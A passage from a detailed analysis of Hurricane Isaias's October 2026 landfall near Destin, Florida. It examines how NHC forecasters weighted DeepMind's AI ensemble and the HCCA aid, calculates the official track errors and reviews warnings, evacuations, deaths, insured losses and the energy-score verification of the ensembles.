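| Advisory 6, 7 October, 10 p.m. | 46.5 | Landfall between Mississippi and the Panhandle | Extra weight | Warning from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the Bay/Gulf county line, Florida |
| Discussion 7, 8 October, 4 a.m. | 40.5 | Landfall near the Alabama–Florida line | Extra weight, as the year's best track aids | Same warning |
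| Advisory 13, 9 October, 4 p.m. | 4.5 | Centre 90 miles south of Pensacola, moving north | Not reported | Same warning |

### The first bulletins

Cangialosi wrote the first advisory on Tropical Depression Nine. He was also the lead author of the report that found GDMI's track forecasts more accurate than the official Atlantic forecasts at most ranges in 2025. He expected the depression to become a hurricane by Thursday and approach the northern Gulf Coast on Friday. No coastal watches were in effect yet, but the National Hurricane Center asked people along that coast to monitor the system closely.

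From its first bulletin, which had the storm approaching on Friday, the official forecast was fast compared with the main physics-based ensembles, which brought the storm ashore at least a day too late. The bulletin didn't quite forecast landfall on Friday, but it implied that the storm was unlikely to be still far out in the Gulf on Saturday. The location was less certain in the official forecast, and Klos reported a landfall zone from New Orleans to Panama City Beach.

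Twelve hours later, Philippe Papin upgraded the depression to Tropical Storm Isaias and forecast rapid rather than steady strengthening. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 3* (2026) still contained no watches, but it warned that part of the northern Gulf Coast would probably need hurricane watches later that day.

Neither advisory names a computer model. The NHC instead explains its reasoning in the forecast discussions, which few people outside the field read, so anyone following only the public advisories would have had no sign that an AI model was influencing the forecast track.

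### The morning of 7 October

The 10 a.m. forecast on 7 October moved the track east. According to EconoTimes, the new track still lay west of the forecast aids GDMI and HCCA.

The NHC had good reasons to stop short. The previous track had put the storm near Mobile, many of the physics-based models were still well to the west, and the depression had existed for less than a day. GDMI had also made a sudden jump during Melissa, so the NHC could not know whether the model's eastern track would last.

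The eastern forecasts affected the alerts sooner than they affected the track. EconoTimes says the stronger, faster forecasts on the eastern side of the guidance led the NHC to issue its coastal watches that morning. The NHC times a watch by when dangerous winds could first arrive, so it can't wait for the models to agree if some credible ones show the storm arriving early.

The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 4* (2026) announced a hurricane watch from Bay St. Louis to Indian Pass, with tropical storm watches at either end. It also announced a storm surge watch for a longer stretch of coast, from the mouth of the Mississippi to Yankeetown on the Florida peninsula. Isaias was still weak, with winds of 45 mph, and was about 540 miles from the mouth of the Mississippi.

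According to the advisory, tropical storm conditions could begin around midday on Friday. That was 50 hours after the advisory, close to the NHC's 48-hour target for watches.

As a rough calculation, suppose the NHC had followed a model that ran 24 hours late. It would have expected the winds at midday on Saturday, so the watch would have been due at midday on Thursday, 26 hours later than the NHC actually issued it and only about 32 hours before landfall. The warning, normally due 36 hours ahead of the winds, would have come at midnight on Thursday, about 12 hours before midday on Friday.

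In practice, the delay would almost certainly have been shorter. Aircraft were measuring the storm's position and speed, and forecasters would have noticed that it was ahead of where a slow model had placed it. They also had several fast forecasts besides GDMI. Still, the calculation suggests that on 7 October the AI models may have been most useful for timing the alerts, although later coverage was mostly about where the storm made landfall.

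### From watches to warnings

That afternoon, *Tropical Storm Isaias continues to strengthen, track shifting east* (Lucey, 2026) covered the 4 p.m. advisory for a television station on the Mississippi coast. Winds had risen to 65 mph, and the NHC expected landfall late on Friday or early on Saturday. The shift in the headline may be a new one that afternoon or the one from that morning. Either way, viewers in Mississippi were hearing that the most likely landfall was moving away from them.

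At 10 p.m. the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 6* (2026) replaced the hurricane watch with a hurricane warning in its central part, from Ocean Springs to the Bay-Gulf county line in Florida, and a tropical storm warning in the rest. A storm surge warning now ran from the mouth of the Mississippi to the Steinhatchee River in Florida. Based on the arrival time in that morning's advisory, the warnings came 38 hours before the first tropical-storm-force winds, two hours earlier than the usual target.

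Gulfport and Biloxi lie between Bay St. Louis and Ocean Springs, so both cities had been in the hurricane watch but were not in the hurricane warning. According to Lowry, the physics-based ensembles forecast landfall near Louisiana or coastal Mississippi, so the NHC had lowered the alert on part of the coast where those models placed the landfall. A forecaster who thought the two groups of models equally likely to be right would have found that hard to justify.

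The decision committed the NHC to the eastern side almost two days before landfall, though it still allowed for the western forecasts. Gulfport and Biloxi still had tropical storm and storm surge warnings, and if the western models were right about the location, they would probably also be right that the storm was slow, which would have left time to extend the hurricane warning. EconoTimes reports that the official forecast that evening continued to give greater weight to GDMI and HCCA.

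Isaias became a hurricane half an hour later, after an aircraft dropped an instrument package into its southwestern side and found stronger winds than expected. Associated Press' *Isaias strengthens into the first hurricane of the Atlantic season* (2026) reported that night's forecast of landfall between the Mississippi coast and the Florida Panhandle late on Friday or early on Saturday. The first advisory had predicted a hurricane on Thursday, so the storm strengthened slightly earlier than predicted. This fitted the AI models' stronger forecasts only loosely, since the official forecast had also been nearly right.

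### Why Papin preferred GDMI and HCCA

Papin returned to write Discussion 7, issued at 4 a.m. on 8 October. The models had changed little since the previous runs. He described the remaining disagreement between the two groups as "across-track differences" and didn't mention a difference in speed. The physics-based models may have caught up somewhat by then, or he may have thought the sideways difference mattered more.

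He kept the track very close to the previous one and wrote that it "continues to lead more on" GDMI and HCCA (presumably he meant "lean") because they had been "our best performing track guidance this year". He also stayed close to both aids in the short-term intensity forecast.

The word "continues" confirms that the preference predated this discussion, and it went back well before Isaias. In August, the National Hurricane Center had placed its track for Iselle, a Pacific tropical storm, closest to the same two aids, GDMI and HCCA. That track ran near the middle of the guidance, so a forecaster who distrusted AI could have drawn much the same line. For Isaias, the two aids were on the eastern side of the guidance in the Gulf, so choosing them meant taking a position on which coast was in most danger.

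Papin's reason was past performance. He described the ridge and trough that would turn Isaias north, but didn't argue that the physics-based models had misplaced either of them. He had stronger evidence during Melissa, when he discounted the GFS partly because its forecasts had been too far east since that storm formed. Isaias had existed for only a day and a half when he wrote Discussion 7, which was too short a time to learn much from errors in earlier forecasts of it.

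The 2026 scores supported this reason, but they came mostly from Pacific storms. The 2025 Atlantic scores are probably more relevant. GDMI clearly beat the official forecast that year at one to three days, and Isaias was now less than two days from land. The case for HCCA was weaker, because its 2025 track errors were slightly larger than the official ones at the same ranges. The two aids also may not have been independent evidence for an eastern track.

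A record of this kind makes a forecaster more likely to choose the right model, but it can't show which model is right about a particular storm. Choosing by past record worked for Isaias, but Papin would have had the same reason for his choice if the storm had hit Gulfport.

### Where Discussion 7 put the landfall

The discussion ends with a table of forecast positions, two of which lie on either side of the coast:

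| Time (UTC) | Forecast position | Forecast wind |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October, 1800 | 28.4°N, 87.6°W, over the Gulf | 90 knots |
| 10 October, 0600 | 31.0°N, 87.6°W, inland | 55 knots |

Both positions have the same longitude, so the forecast storm moves due north between them and crosses the coast at 87.6°W, near Orange Beach, Alabama, just west of the Florida border. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update* (2026) put the actual landfall near Destin, at 30.4°N, 86.5°W, at about 0130 UTC on 10 October.

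A degree of latitude is 60 nautical miles. A degree of longitude is shorter away from the equator, by a factor equal to the cosine of the latitude, which is 0.8625 at 30.4°N. The distance between the forecast path and Destin was therefore:

(87.6 − 86.5) × 60 × 0.8625 = 57 nautical miles

This is about 65 ordinary miles. To find the forecast time, start with the storm's forecast speed:

(31.0 − 28.4) × 60 / 12 = 13 knots

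At that speed, the forecast storm would have taken 9.2 hours to travel the 120 nautical miles from the first position north to Destin's latitude. It would have arrived at about 0315 UTC, an hour and three-quarters after the real landfall. The Alabama coast is slightly farther south, so the storm would have come ashore there at around 0230, an hour late.

The full track error at landfall combines the sideways error with the delay. At 0130 UTC the forecast storm was 7.5 hours past its first position and had moved 97.5 nautical miles north, to about 30.0°N. It was 57 nautical miles west of the real storm and about 22 south of it. The track error was therefore:

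√(57² + 22²) = 61 nautical miles

### Was that a good forecast?

Discussion 7 appeared 40.5 hours before landfall, but its forecast hours count from 0600 UTC, three hours earlier. For scoring purposes, landfall came at 43.5 hours. The NHC publishes averages for 24 and 48 hours, and a straight line between them gives a rough figure for the time in between:

| Distance in nautical miles | 24 hours | 48 hours | Estimate for 43.5 hours |
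|---|---|---|---|
| Average official error, 2020–24 | 34 | 59 | 54 |
| Average official error, 2025 | 31.1 | 49.2 | 45.8 |
| Average GDMI error, 2025 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 38.6 |
| Radius of the 2026 forecast cone | 39 | 62 | 58 |
| Error of Discussion 7 at landfall | | | 61 |

The forecast was somewhat worse than usual. Its error was about 13% larger than the five-year average and a third larger than the average for 2025, when, according to CIRA, official Atlantic track forecasts beat the five-year average at every range. Forecasters also had the extra aircraft data that usually make forecasts better than average when a storm threatens the US coast. Destin was almost exactly on the eastern edge of the cone, which is also consistent with a somewhat larger error than usual.

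The official track, which drew on the AI model, was slightly less accurate than usual at this lead time. However, the error of 61 nautical miles is well within the normal range, and one forecast position is a very small sample. The landfall position is also preliminary.

About half of the westward error appeared in the last few hours before landfall. At 4 p.m. on 9 October, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Advisory Number 13* (2026) placed the centre at 29.2°N, 87.0°W. The track in Discussion 7 put it 31 nautical miles farther west and 9 farther south at that time, a total error of about 33 nautical miles. The storm then moved another 26 nautical miles east before landfall, while the forecast track continued due north.

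This suggests that the forecast had the large turn to the north about right but ended the eastward motion too soon. Papin expected the trough to capture Isaias and bend its path back to the west once it was inland. If the trough began to pull on the storm later than he expected, or less strongly, Isaias would have kept drifting east as it approached the coast. The positions alone can't confirm this. The NHC also rounds them to a tenth of a degree, or about 5 nautical miles east to west, so the exact split between early and late error is uncertain.

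The western alternative, a track to Gulfport, would have missed Destin by about 135 nautical miles even with perfect timing, more than twice the sideways error of the official track.

### What it means to lean on a model

NHC forecasters "leaned heavily" on DeepMind's model but did not copy its track. On the morning of 7 October the official track lay west of GDMI, and a day later Papin still kept close to his colleagues' previous forecast and named HCCA alongside GDMI. Local 10 had said in September that human forecasters generally interpret a model's raw output and reshape it for the people at risk.

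Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much extra weight the eastern aids may have had. The Eyewall's *Hurricane Isaias is strengthening, and should have broad impacts* described one group of models as pointing toward Louisiana or Mississippi and the other toward Mobile or Destin. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the western models all pointed to Gulfport, 135 nautical miles west of Destin, and that GDMI pointed exactly to Destin. A plain average of five western aids and GDMI, the same mix as in the NHC's track consensus, would have crossed the coast 112 nautical miles west of Destin. The official track crossed 57 nautical miles west of it. To get there by blending the two positions, a forecaster would have to give the eastern one a weight of:

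(135 − 57) / 135 = 58%

GDMI would have had a weight of about 17% in the plain average. On these assumptions, the NHC gave the eastern position more than three times that weight, but moved only a little more than halfway toward it.

The implied weight depends a lot on where GDMI actually pointed. If GDMI and HCCA both pointed to Pensacola, 36 nautical miles west of Destin, the same official track would imply a weight of 79%. If they both pointed to the Alabama–Florida line, the NHC was following them almost exactly. Forecasters also draw the track by judgment, influenced by their previous forecast, rather than calculating it from a chosen weight.

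This uncertainty makes it difficult to say whether the westward error came from the model or the forecasters. The NHC lost accuracy by not following GDMI all the way if the model forecast landfall at Destin on the morning of 8 October, but if it forecast landfall in Alabama, most of the NHC's error came from the model. Lowry reports that DeepMind's models were closer to Destin than the other systems three days before landfall. That makes some loss from caution plausible, although the models may not have been exactly right. Papin gave no landfall points for the individual aids, so settling the question would require GDMI's own positions from that run.

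The pattern also resembles the Lowell forecasts of September, in which the NHC moved its track toward the islands in small steps. For Isaias, the known moves on 7 October were to the east, and the track then stopped 57 nautical miles short. A single large move on the morning of 7 October might have been more accurate, but it would have required the NHC to trust a model in its second season over most of the physics-based guidance, for the first Atlantic hurricane of the year.

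### The coast under warning

Destin was under a hurricane watch from 58.5 hours before landfall, when the NHC first issued it, and under a hurricane warning from 46.5 hours before. The warning still covered the same stretch of coast in Advisory 13, a few hours before the storm arrived.

The warning covered about 210 miles of coast. Destin was well inside it, with about 140 miles of warned coast to its west and 75 to its east. The warning extended about 130 miles east of the official track's landfall point in Discussion 7, but only about 75 miles west of it.

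The NHC had reason to extend the warning farther east, whatever it thought of the AI models. A hurricane moving north usually has its strongest winds on its eastern side, where the storm's forward motion adds to the wind. The surge is also worse there, because the wind blows the water toward the land. In Advisory 4, the NHC wrote that the deepest water would be near and east of the landfall point, and it forecast 5 to 7 feet of surge above ground for the coast from Ocean Springs to Indian Pass.

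The direction of the track error therefore helped Destin. The forecast landfall at Orange Beach put the town about 65 miles away on the storm's stronger side, which gave residents good reason to prepare for hurricane conditions. An equally large error in the other direction would have put the forecast landfall beyond Panama City, with Destin on the weaker side. Residents might then have expected to avoid the worst of the storm, although a hurricane warning would probably still have been in effect.

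News coverage on 8 October continued to describe a broad threat. CBS News' *Hurricane Isaias strengthens to Category 2, threatens northern Gulf Coast* (2026) gave the danger zone as Mississippi to the Florida Panhandle, which fairly summarised the official alerts. People in Destin could act on the warning without knowing that the centre of the track was in Alabama, or which model had moved it from Mobile.

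## 9 October and after: landfall near Destin and the damage

Isaias strengthened overnight, and by Friday morning it was a Category 3 hurricane threatening the Panhandle. Lowry (2026), in *Isaias a Major Hurricane, Poised to Strike the Northern Gulf Coast*, reported that an Air Force Reserve crew had found falling pressure and winds above 120 mph about 200 miles south of the coast.

Isaias was crossing a warm eddy, a rotating pool of water that had broken away from the Loop Current, which carries warm water from the Caribbean through the Gulf. A hurricane's winds normally stir up cooler water from below, which reduces the storm's supply of heat. In an eddy like this one, the warm layer is so deep that the stirring mostly brings up more warm water.

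Strong high-level winds surrounded the storm. But its core had stayed sheltered from the shear while the storm strengthened over the previous 12 hours, Lanza (2026) wrote in *Isaias, now a major hurricane, will approach the western Florida Panhandle tonight*. A dip in the jet stream was bringing more shear, and the main uncertainty was when that shear would reach the core. According to Lowry, Friday morning's model runs delayed most of the weakening until the last hours before landfall. The NHC raised its highest surge forecast to 6 to 9 feet, for the coast from the Alabama line to just east of Destin.

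Isaias weakened before landfall. The National Hurricane Center used radar to place the landfall near Destin at about 8:30 p.m. Central time (9:30 p.m. Eastern), with sustained winds of 105 mph and a central pressure of 971 millibars. The winds had dropped by at least 15 mph since the morning, probably because of increasing wind shear. The storm was moving just east of north at 19 mph, about twice its speed on Thursday morning. A fast hurricane carries its winds farther inland before the loss of warm water weakens it.

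### A late first hurricane

Isaias became a hurricane at 0330 UTC on 8 October, when it was still the evening of 7 October in the United States, so accounts differ on the date. Davis (2026) noted in *Rapid Reaction*, for the North Carolina State Climate Office, that the season was then more than four months old. The late date tied a record.

Isaias was also the first hurricane to strike the United States since Hurricane Milton hit Florida's west coast on 9 October 2024, exactly two years earlier. It was therefore the first US hurricane landfall for which NHC forecasters had guidance from DeepMind's model.

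### Who was told to leave

Officials ordered evacuations on Thursday 8 October, the day after the NHC issued its hurricane warning. *Officials have ordered evacuations along the Gulf coast in seven counties* (Wood, 2026) reported that afternoon that people had already begun leaving low-lying coastal areas. *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties* (ABC News, 2026) lists the seven Florida counties as Escambia, Santa Rosa, Okaloosa (which includes Destin), Walton, Bay, Gulf and Franklin.

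Wood's report appeared about 29 hours before landfall. People had less time than that to leave safely, because the NHC had said tropical storm conditions could begin around midday on Friday, about 21 hours after the report.

In Escambia County, which includes Pensacola, the evacuation orders covered zones A and B, all mobile homes and other low-lying areas, according to *Evacuation Order Issued For Escambia Zones A&B, All Mobile Homes, Low-Lying Areas* (2026). The county also opened shelters. In Alabama, Governor Kay Ivey ordered visitors and other non-residents to leave Gulf Shores, Orange Beach and Dauphin Island.

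Officials don't appear to have published how many people left. On Friday morning WSB-TV's *Hurricane Isaias* (2026) reported from Navarre Beach, a barrier-island community between Pensacola and Destin, that some homeowners were following the orders and others were staying. ABC News reported that Florida had more than 300 state troopers ready to help with evacuations and rescues and was preparing more than 100 ambulances.

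### Wind and surge

The highest gust in the NHC's landfall bulletin was 116 mph, at a station near Santa Rosa Sound, where the sustained wind reached 91 mph. A station near Pensacola measured a gust of 100 mph. Later that evening, 95KSJ's *Hurricane Isaias On Land, Moving North* (2026) gave a Pensacola gust of 102 mph. CBS News' *Hurricane Isaias leaves trail of destruction in Southeast* (2026) placed some of the most violent gusts in Milton, a town northeast of Pensacola.

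All these places are west of where the centre came ashore, which is usually the weaker side of a hurricane moving north. The stations are too few to show which side of Isaias was stronger, because the worst winds may have missed every instrument to the east. But the readings show that the Pensacola area had strong winds even though landfall was 40 miles away.

The surge was lower than officials had feared. A gauge at Panama City Beach measured water 5.6 feet above the average of each day's higher high tide, which is roughly the depth of flooding on normally dry land nearby. NPR's *At least 2 deaths attributed to Isaias after hurricane bashes Florida* (2026) reports a surge of about 5 feet, against a forecast of 6 to 9 feet that assumed landfall at high tide. Isaias arrived about two hours before high tide in Destin.

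That comparison is a little unfair to the forecast. Panama City Beach is east of the stretch where the NHC had predicted 6 to 9 feet, and the gauge reading fits the 5 to 7 feet the NHC had forecast on Wednesday for a longer part of the coast. The location of the landfall probably also reduced the surge farther west. When the centre reached Destin, most of the coast with the highest surge forecast was on the storm's western side, where the winds blew out to sea.

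### Deaths

Officials kept confirming deaths for several days after landfall, while crews quickly restored power. The first three rows below come from NPR's Saturday report and its Sunday update (Chappell, 2026, *At least 4 deaths attributed to Isaias after hurricane bashes Florida*). The last row combines separate counts for the two states.

| Time (Central) | Deaths confirmed | Customers without power |
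|---|---|---|
| Saturday 10 October, early | Not reported | Close to 900,000 |
| Saturday 10 October, 10:50 a.m. | At least 2 | About 780,000 |
| Sunday 11 October, morning | At least 4 | More than 390,000 |
| Tuesday 13 October | At least 8 | Not reported |

The first two deaths happened when trees fell on houses. Rescuers in Escambia County found one victim pinned under a tree shortly before 9 p.m. on Friday. The other died overnight in Jefferson County, Alabama, which includes Birmingham and is about 200 miles inland.

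Sutton and Torres (2026) reported in *Gov. Ron DeSantis confirms 2 storm-related deaths in Florida from Hurricane Isaias* that Florida's governor had confirmed a second death in the state by Saturday afternoon. This person, also in Escambia County, died of carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator running in a garage. On Monday, Everett (2026) reported two deaths in Alabama in *Hurricane Isaias kills two in Alabama*.

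DeSantis raised the Florida total to six on Tuesday. The four new deaths included one in a car crash at a junction where the traffic signal wasn't working, and those of two people whose medical treatment the storm had disrupted, according to Singh (2026), *Six deaths confirmed in Florida from Hurricane Isaias, governor says*. Florida's count was still six the next day, according to Rohrer (2026), *The Panhandle continues to recover from Isaias as more deaths are reported*. This appears to be the latest official figure, so the known total for the two states is eight. It could still rise, because deaths from disrupted medical care can take a long time to identify.

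Six of the eight deaths have a reported cause. Falling trees killed two people, and four others died from accidents or disruptions that followed the storm. None of the six drowned, though Lowry had warned on Friday that water has historically caused about 90% of hurricane deaths.

### Damage on the coast and inland

A power "customer" is usually a household or business, so the outages affected considerably more than 900,000 people. In Florida, more than 430,000 customers were still without power on Saturday afternoon. DeSantis said that more than 80% of residents had lost power in the worst-hit counties, such as Santa Rosa, Walton, and the inland counties of Holmes and Washington. In Alabama, Everett reported that nearly 300,000 customers lost power over the weekend and that crews had reconnected more than 80% of them by Sunday.

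Reported damage to buildings stretched along about 90 miles of coast. The Associated Press's *Hurricane Isaias kills at least 4, knocks out power to 900,000* (2026) described roofs torn off buildings in Pensacola and Panama City Beach. In Milton, a woman told CBS News that she was lying in her room when a tree fell on her home. News photographs show a wrecked gas station in East Milton and an overturned truck in a flooded parking lot at Tiger Point, near Pensacola.

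There are far fewer reports from Destin, but the storm forced a restaurant in neighbouring Fort Walton Beach to close. Interstate 10, the coastal Route 98 and all the state's bridges were open on Saturday morning.

Isaias weakened quickly over land. By 5 a.m. on Saturday its sustained winds had fallen to 35 mph, and it was no longer tropical. But it brought severe thunderstorms to central Georgia that morning, and flash flood warnings extended to the Carolinas and the Tennessee Valley.

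Ford (2026) reported in *Isaias causes localized flooding, thousands of power outages in NC* that rivers overflowed in western North Carolina and water covered some low crossings. Forecasters told the station that the flooding was far smaller in scale than that from Helene, the 2024 hurricane that devastated the region. Davis noted that both storms had strengthened rapidly over a very warm Gulf on their way to Florida. But the remnants of Isaias passed over Tennessee, west of North Carolina's mountains, and did not hit them directly.

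### What it cost

Catastrophe-modelling firms estimate insured losses soon after a hurricane by combining its winds and surge with data on the buildings in its path. Reuters' *Insured losses from Hurricane Isaias could reach $2 billion, Verisk says* (2026) reported the first of three estimates for Isaias. Rabb's *KCC Says Isaias Insured Losses to Be $3 Billion* (2026) reported the second, from Karen Clark & Co., and Evans's *Moody’s estimates insured losses from hurricane Isaias in $2.5bn to $4.5bn range* (2026) reported the third.

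| Date | Firm | Estimated insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October | Verisk | $1 billion to $2 billion |
| 15 October | Karen Clark & Co. | About $3 billion |
| 16 October | Moody's | $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion |

The ranges from Verisk and Moody's don't overlap, so the cost was still very uncertain a week after landfall. On 18 October, Recamara (2026), in *Isaias spared Gulf energy infrastructure as modelers' loss estimates settle*, gave the range as $1 billion to $3 billion, which leaves out much of Moody's estimate. Recamara also reported that refineries near the storm kept running and that Moody's expected offshore energy output to recover within weeks.

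Actual claims give a lower but incomplete figure. By 25 October, insurers had received about 55,000 claims in Florida, with losses of nearly $582 million, according to Beinsure's *Hurricane Isaias generated more than 55K insurance claims in Florida* (2026). That is an average of about $10,600 per claim. The count excludes Alabama and other states, and any later claims.

No newer loss figure appears to have come out in November or early December. The total cost must be higher than the insured cost, since it includes uninsured homes, damaged public property and lost business. Verisk and Karen Clark & Co. counted surge damage only where it was privately insured, which leaves out losses covered by the federal flood insurance that many coastal homeowners have.

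### Did the eastern forecast change what people did?

The timing is consistent with DeepMind's forecast having influenced the evacuation orders. They came the day after the hurricane warning, while the National Hurricane Center was still basing its track mainly on GDMI and HCCA. But officials would probably have ordered evacuations after a similar warning whichever model it was based on, so the timing alone can't show how much DeepMind's forecast mattered.

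The evacuation orders suggest that officials paid more attention to the surge than to the centre of the track. All seven Florida counties with orders were under the storm surge warning, and two of them, Gulf and Franklin, were east of the hurricane warning. Thursday morning's forecast track came ashore near Orange Beach, Alabama, but Ivey's order there applied only to visitors.

A forecast for Mississippi might have led to some of the same evacuation orders. Pensacola would have been about 115 miles east of a landfall at Gulfport, on the side of the storm where surge is usually worst, so Escambia County might still have evacuated its barrier islands. Officials in Okaloosa, Walton and Bay counties would have had less reason to act.

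The predicted arrival time may have mattered more. If the NHC had relied on a model that predicted arrival 24 hours too late, its warning could have come 26 hours later than it did. Officials issued orders in all seven Florida counties within about 17 hours of the real warning. If they had taken as long after the delayed warning, the last orders would have come at about 5 p.m. on Friday, three and a half hours before landfall and after dangerous winds were due to begin.

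This is a worst case, because forecasters would probably have noticed the error and counties can order evacuations before a warning. DeepMind's model also wasn't the only one with a fast forecast.

No emergency managers appear to have said publicly what information they relied on. The Escambia officials quoted by ABC News urged people to finish preparing and to leave the islands and low ground, but didn't mention any model. They may not have known that an AI model had influenced the forecast track.

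Nobody appears to have measured how many lives or how much money the AI guidance saved. To estimate the lives, researchers would need to know how many people left, how many would have left under a later or more westerly forecast, and how many of those who otherwise would have stayed would have died. No figure is available for how many people left. The reported causes of death don't help much, because a more accurate landfall forecast wouldn't obviously have saved someone hit by a falling tree near Birmingham or poisoned by a generator after the storm. The death toll also doesn't reflect any drownings the evacuations prevented.

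The financial savings are just as hard to find in the insurance figures, because better warning does little to prevent damage to houses. Some families and businesses in Gulfport and Biloxi, Mississippi, may have saved money because the cities were outside the hurricane warning and they didn't evacuate for a hurricane that made landfall about 150 miles away.

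## After the storm: how accurate the forecasts were

On 16 October, a week after landfall, Lowry published an early comparison of the Isaias forecasts by HurriLab, a weather-technology company in North Carolina. The ensembles fell into three groups:

| Ensembles | Track | Landfall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's current versions | Very low scores at every forecast time, almost tied with one another | Closest to Destin, and right to within a few hours about three days ahead |
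| European and American AI ensembles | Much better than the physics-based ensembles from the same two centres | More accurate than the physics-based ensembles |
| European and American physics-based ensembles | Errors more than double the five-year average | Too far west and at least 24 hours late |

The near-tie among DeepMind's versions makes it less important that neither Google nor the NHC has said which one produced GDMI.

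For this storm, the forecasting method seems to have affected the errors more than the starting analysis did. The American AI ensemble starts from American analyses, yet it did much better than the European physics-based ensemble, which starts from the European Centre's. DeepMind's model and the European AI ensemble both start from European analyses, so the gap between them probably comes from the networks themselves.

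Lowry compares DeepMind's model only with global ensembles, so the comparison doesn't show whether it beat HCCA, the HAFS hurricane models or the NHC's official forecast on the track of Isaias. NHC director Michael Brennan did tell Meszaros that DeepMind's model had beaten the other models on the storm's path, but he compared it with the NHC's own forecast only on intensity.

### How the fair energy score works

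HurriLab ranked the ensembles by their fair energy scores, for which lower is better. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring* (2026) gives the formula for an ensemble, written here for N members:

(1/N) Σ‖xₙ − y‖ − [1 / 2N(N − 1)] Σ‖xₙ − xₘ‖

For a storm track, xₙ is the position that member n forecasts, y is the storm's real position at that time, and the double bars mean the distance between two points. The second sum covers every pair of different members, counted in both orders. The score is the members' average distance from the real storm, minus half their average distance from each other. It also counts errors of timing, because a forecast storm that is on the right path but running late is in the wrong place at any given moment.

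Suppose three members forecast landfall on a straight coast, at 0, 20 and 40 km west of where the storm really arrives. Their average distance from the real landfall is 20 km. The distances between them are 20, 20 and 40 km, which average 26.7, and half of that is 13.3. The score is 20 − 13.3, or about 6.7 km. The table repeats the calculation for four other invented ensembles:

| Members' landfalls, in km from the real one | Average distance from the real landfall | Half the average distance between members | Score |
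|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20 and 40 west | 20 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 200, 240 and 280 west | 240 | 26.7 | 213.3 |
| All three 240 west | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| All three 20 west | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 200 west, 0 and 200 east | 133.3 | 133.3 | 0 |

Closer agreement among ensemble members by itself makes the score worse, although Lowry's description of the score as combining track error with "how closely ensemble members agree" could suggest the opposite. Moving three members from 200, 240 and 280 km to a unanimous 240 km leaves their average error unchanged but removes the spread that the score subtracts from it. Agreement improves the score only when the members gather around the right place, because that reduces their average error by more than it reduces the spread.

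The last row of the table shows the risk of judging an ensemble from a single storm. The members in that row cover 400 km of coast, which would be nearly useless to an emergency manager, yet they get the same score as three perfect forecasts. Larger ensembles are less prone to this, and fifty members spaced evenly over the same 400 km would score about 33 km. But the formula is only meant to be right on average over many cases, and one storm supplies very few.

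*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) shows that the energy score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities give the best expected score. Over many cases, forecasters therefore can't improve their score by exaggerating or hiding doubt.

DeepMind's model may still have had a slight advantage, because DeepMind trained it on the continuous ranked probability score, which is closely related to the energy score used here. *STIPP* (2026) explains that the two scores are the same when the forecast is for a single number. This doesn't make the test unfair, and the physics-based ensembles also did much worse on plain track error.

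The correction for ensemble size matters because DeepMind runs up to 1,000 members and the American physics-based ensemble has 31. The ordinary energy score divides the second sum by 2N² instead of 2N(N − 1). This understates the spread because it includes each member's distance from itself, which is always zero. For the first ensemble in the table, using the ordinary formula would raise the score from 6.7 to 11.1 km. The effect is much smaller with dozens of members. If members are 100 km apart on average, the ordinary score is higher than the corrected one by 1.6 km for a 31-member ensemble and by 0.05 km for one with 1,000. Ensemble size therefore can't explain a wide gap between DeepMind and the rest, with or without the correction.

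The correction also assumes that the members are independent draws from the same distribution. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) points out that the score is no longer fair when they aren't. DeepMind's members come from four trained copies of the network, so members from the same copy may resemble each other, and the assumption holds only roughly. This could affect close comparisons, such as the one among DeepMind's own versions, but probably not the ranking of the three groups.

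### Where and when Isaias came ashore

The NHC's average three-day track error for 2020–24, 90 nautical miles, is a benchmark for DeepMind's landfall timing. If that error is equally large across the track and along it, each part is about 64 nautical miles. Isaias would cover that distance in just under four hours at 19 mph, its speed at landfall, or in eight hours at 8 knots, its speed on Thursday morning.

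An error of a few hours is therefore about average for an official three-day forecast, or somewhat better. The physics-based ensembles' error of a day or more was much larger than normal, so part of DeepMind's lead on timing came from their unusually bad forecast.

The physics-based ensembles' errors in place and time are also large enough to explain their poor track scores. Take a hypothetical forecast that puts Isaias ashore at Gulfport, 135 nautical miles west of Destin, and 24 hours late. If the forecast storm is moving north at 6 knots, it is still 144 nautical miles south of Gulfport when the real storm reaches Destin. The track error at that moment is:

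√(135² + 144²) = 197 nautical miles

This error is 2.2 times the official three-day average, consistent with Lowry's "more than double". He doesn't say whose five-year average he means, but forecasters usually use the NHC's. The delay accounts for slightly more than half of the squared error. If these models had correctly sent the storm to Destin but with the same delay, they would still have been 144 nautical miles off and scored badly.

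Lowry doesn't say how far DeepMind's predicted landfall was from the actual one. The "closest" forecast could still have missed by some distance, and the official track of 8 October, which relied on GDMI and HCCA, put landfall about 65 miles too far west.

### How strong the storm became

DeepMind's model did less well on the intensity of Isaias. Brennan told Meszaros that it didn't match the NHC's blended forecast. He probably meant the official forecast, which draws on several models, but he could have meant a consensus aid such as HCCA. Either reading would fit the season's earlier results, in which HCCA had the lowest intensity errors and GDMI was about level with the NHC. Brennan gave no figures, and as the NHC's director he has some interest in its forecasts looking good.

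NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), published on 24 November, gives the storm's top sustained winds as 120 mph, or about 105 knots. By landfall they had dropped to 105 mph. The forecasts with published details compare with those winds as follows:

| Forecast | Peak winds | Winds at landfall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 1,000-member ensemble, 6 October | At least 111 mph in 55% of members | At least 111 mph in 22% of members |
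| NHC, 8 October, 4 a.m. | 110 mph | Probably a little under 105 mph |
| DeepMind's 1,000-member ensemble, 9 October, morning | Not reported | Near the peak until the last few hours, then weaker |
| HAFS-B, 9 October, morning | 140 mph | Below the peak |
| Observed (preliminary) | 120 mph | 105 mph |

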